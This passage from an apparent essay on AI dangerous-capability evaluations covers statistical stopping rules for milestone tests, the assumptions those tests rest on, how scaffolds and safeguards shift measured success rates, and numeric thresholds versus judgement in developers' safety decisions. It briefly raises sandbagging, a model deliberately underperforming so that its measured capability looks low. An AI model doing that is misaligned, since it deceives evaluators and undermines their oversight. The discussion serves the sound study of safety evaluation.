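- Under "full retention", the model keeps every milestone it has passed, and a failure costs only the attempt.

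The target is at most a 1% chance that the model completes the task, with 97.5% confidence. Observing no successes in the sampled runs then supports a claim about 169 attempts under full reset, but only ten under full retention.

The calculation for full reset takes a few steps:

1. If each milestone has a success rate of 8.8%, forty failures in forty runs have a probability of 2.5%. Higher rates are ruled out at the chosen confidence. Unequal rates can also fit the record, but they give a smaller chance of passing all four milestones in a row.
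2. The chance of passing four milestones in a row is at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%.
3. In B attempts, a series of four successes can start in at most B − 3 places. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most (B − 3) × 0.006%, which stays under 1% up to B = 169.

This bound is slightly cautious, because a new series can start only after a failure. A computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185 attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also give a limit of 166 complete trials. Each trial runs from the start to the first failure and can use up to four attempts, so the two limits are in different units.

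Under full retention, the model needs only four successes anywhere in the series. At 8.8% per milestone, the chance of this is 0.8% in ten attempts, just over 1% in eleven, and above 99.9% in 169. The same 40 failures are therefore compatible with a 1% risk or near-certain success over 169 attempts, depending on whether the model can save its progress. With a single checkpoint after the second milestone, their counting bound supports 20 attempts.

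For hacking, retention seems the safer assumption. A stolen password still works after the next step fails, and an agent can leave notes for the next agent. Full reset fits better if a failure alerts the defenders, who then close every way in.

The reset rule also determines how quickly the required number of failed runs grows with the number of attempts allowed. When the risk is small and there are four milestones, allowing 16 times as many attempts roughly doubles the required number under full reset, raises it about fourfold with a checkpoint in the middle, and raises it sixteenfold under full retention. In one example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, with a million attempts and a target risk of 0.01%, the test requires about 1,200 failed runs under full reset and 16 million under full retention.

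Their results also show that, as the target risk shrinks, the best plan divides those runs equally among the milestones in stretches that would still be hard to complete within the attacker's budget. It assigns almost none to stretches that the attacker would nearly always complete by trying often enough. Steps that are certain to succeed can reduce the number of runs needed, because the attacker has to repeat them after each failure, which uses up attempts. In a six-step example with three such steps and a budget of 100 attempts, accounting for this repetition reduces the number of failed runs needed from 78 to 63.

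All these guarantees require the evaluator to fix the design before seeing any results, and they apply only if every run fails. They also depend on an assumption that the test itself cannot check. Whatever has happened so far in a real attack, the model's chance of passing the next milestone must be no higher than in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the "transport assumption" and list several ways it can fail:

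- The prepared starting points may differ from the situations that a model reaches by itself. They cite work by Højmark and colleagues in which estimates from milestones could understate how often a model completed the whole task.
- The model may improve from one attempt to the next.
- Several attempts may have a common cause of success. Suppose a two-milestone task with full retention goes smoothly in 10% of attacks, for instance because the target uses outdated software, and fails completely in the rest. Each milestone has a success rate of 10% in fresh tests. Two independent attempts would complete the task 1% of the time, but the true figure is 10%.

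A second route to the goal would also invalidate the result, because the model could skip the milestones it failed. For these reasons they present their analysis of the Gemini record as a conditional calculation and make no claim about how safe those models were.

### Better elicitation changes the rate itself

A stopping rule treats p as fixed, but p depends on the set-up used in the runs, and the next user may have a better one. The Mythos Preview card reports that Claude Opus 4.6 made a piece of software 190 times as fast with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software around the model) and 427 times as fast with an experimental one. The card equates a speed-up of 200 with about eight hours of expert work and one of 300 with about 40 hours. The model was therefore below the eight-hour mark with the standard scaffold and well above the 40-hour mark with the experimental one.

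Simple mistakes can have the same effect. Anthropic found that its tests had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context even when they could handle a million. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6, and the corrected scores did not change its conclusions.

Safeguards also change the success rate. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one underlying model with different safeguards. An early variant with the external biological filters switched off rarely refused requests on a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The updated variant's success rate on that test would be zero, but that rate measures its willingness to help, and it would be different for an attacker who got around the refusals. To measure capability, the evaluator should test a variant without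 safeguards. A model that deliberately performed below its ability would also have a misleadingly low success rate, although Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances of this.

A "below" verdict therefore applies only to the set-up tested, at the level of skill and effort that went into it. An evaluator can leave room for improvement by testing against a lower threshold. If better tools might double the success rate before the next evaluation, the evaluator should test against 10% instead of 20%, which takes 29 straight failures instead of 14. The evaluator has to base this allowance on how much elicitation has improved results for earlier models, because it can't be derived from the runs themselves. Opus 4.6 suggests that a factor of two is not extreme.

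### Numerical thresholds or overall judgement

The main argument for numerical thresholds is that they limit what a developer can decide after seeing the results. If the developer writes down a threshold, an error bound and a stopping rule in advance, an outsider can check whether it followed them. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, that such commitments are missing. He agrees with Anthropic that its new model does not cross the CB-2 threshold, but asks what higher number would have led to the opposite conclusion. He thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by feel, usually but not always with good results.

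Mowshowitz's main disagreement with Anthropic concerns automated research. He cites a METR estimate that AI was accelerating AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. In September, Anthropic had given the absence of a sustained doubling as one of its reasons for placing a model below this threshold. The estimate is clearly "undecided" because its range includes a doubling. More measurements might not have settled the question in time for the release, but a rule about undecided results would have. Anthropic concluded that its model had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz thinks it should have concluded the opposite. Without a default for undecided results fixed in advance, both can claim to be reading the evidence correctly.

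The argument for judgement is that a precise score can still measure the wrong thing. In September, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people instead of real ones. It also plans to drop its test on evading DNA screening because the automatic grader can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not. Under a rigid rule, Anthropic would have had to act on both scores. Evaluators who use judgement can also consider evidence that has no pass mark. Experts who worked with Mythos Preview noticed that it proposed needlessly complicated plans and rarely challenged a user's bad assumptions, and Anthropic counted these weaknesses as evidence that the model was below CB-2.

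But the manipulation test also shows the danger of relying on judgement. If a developer can declare a test uninformative once a model has passed its mark, the mark does not constrain the developer. The objection to that test may well be correct, but it would have been more convincing before the result. In the April card, Anthropic writes that its assessments rely increasingly on subjective judgement, and that it is less confident in its conclusion about automated research than it was for any earlier model.

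The two approaches are easier to combine than the dispute suggests. A developer can leave the final decision to judgement and still write down, for each test, which result would count as a warning, how many runs it will make, and what it will do if the result is undecided or the test is saturated. It can depart from the plan, but must publicly explain why. This requires no extra runs. It is harder to find tests that a dangerous model would pass and a safe one would fail, and Anthropic's experience suggests that such tests are already scarce for the most capable models.
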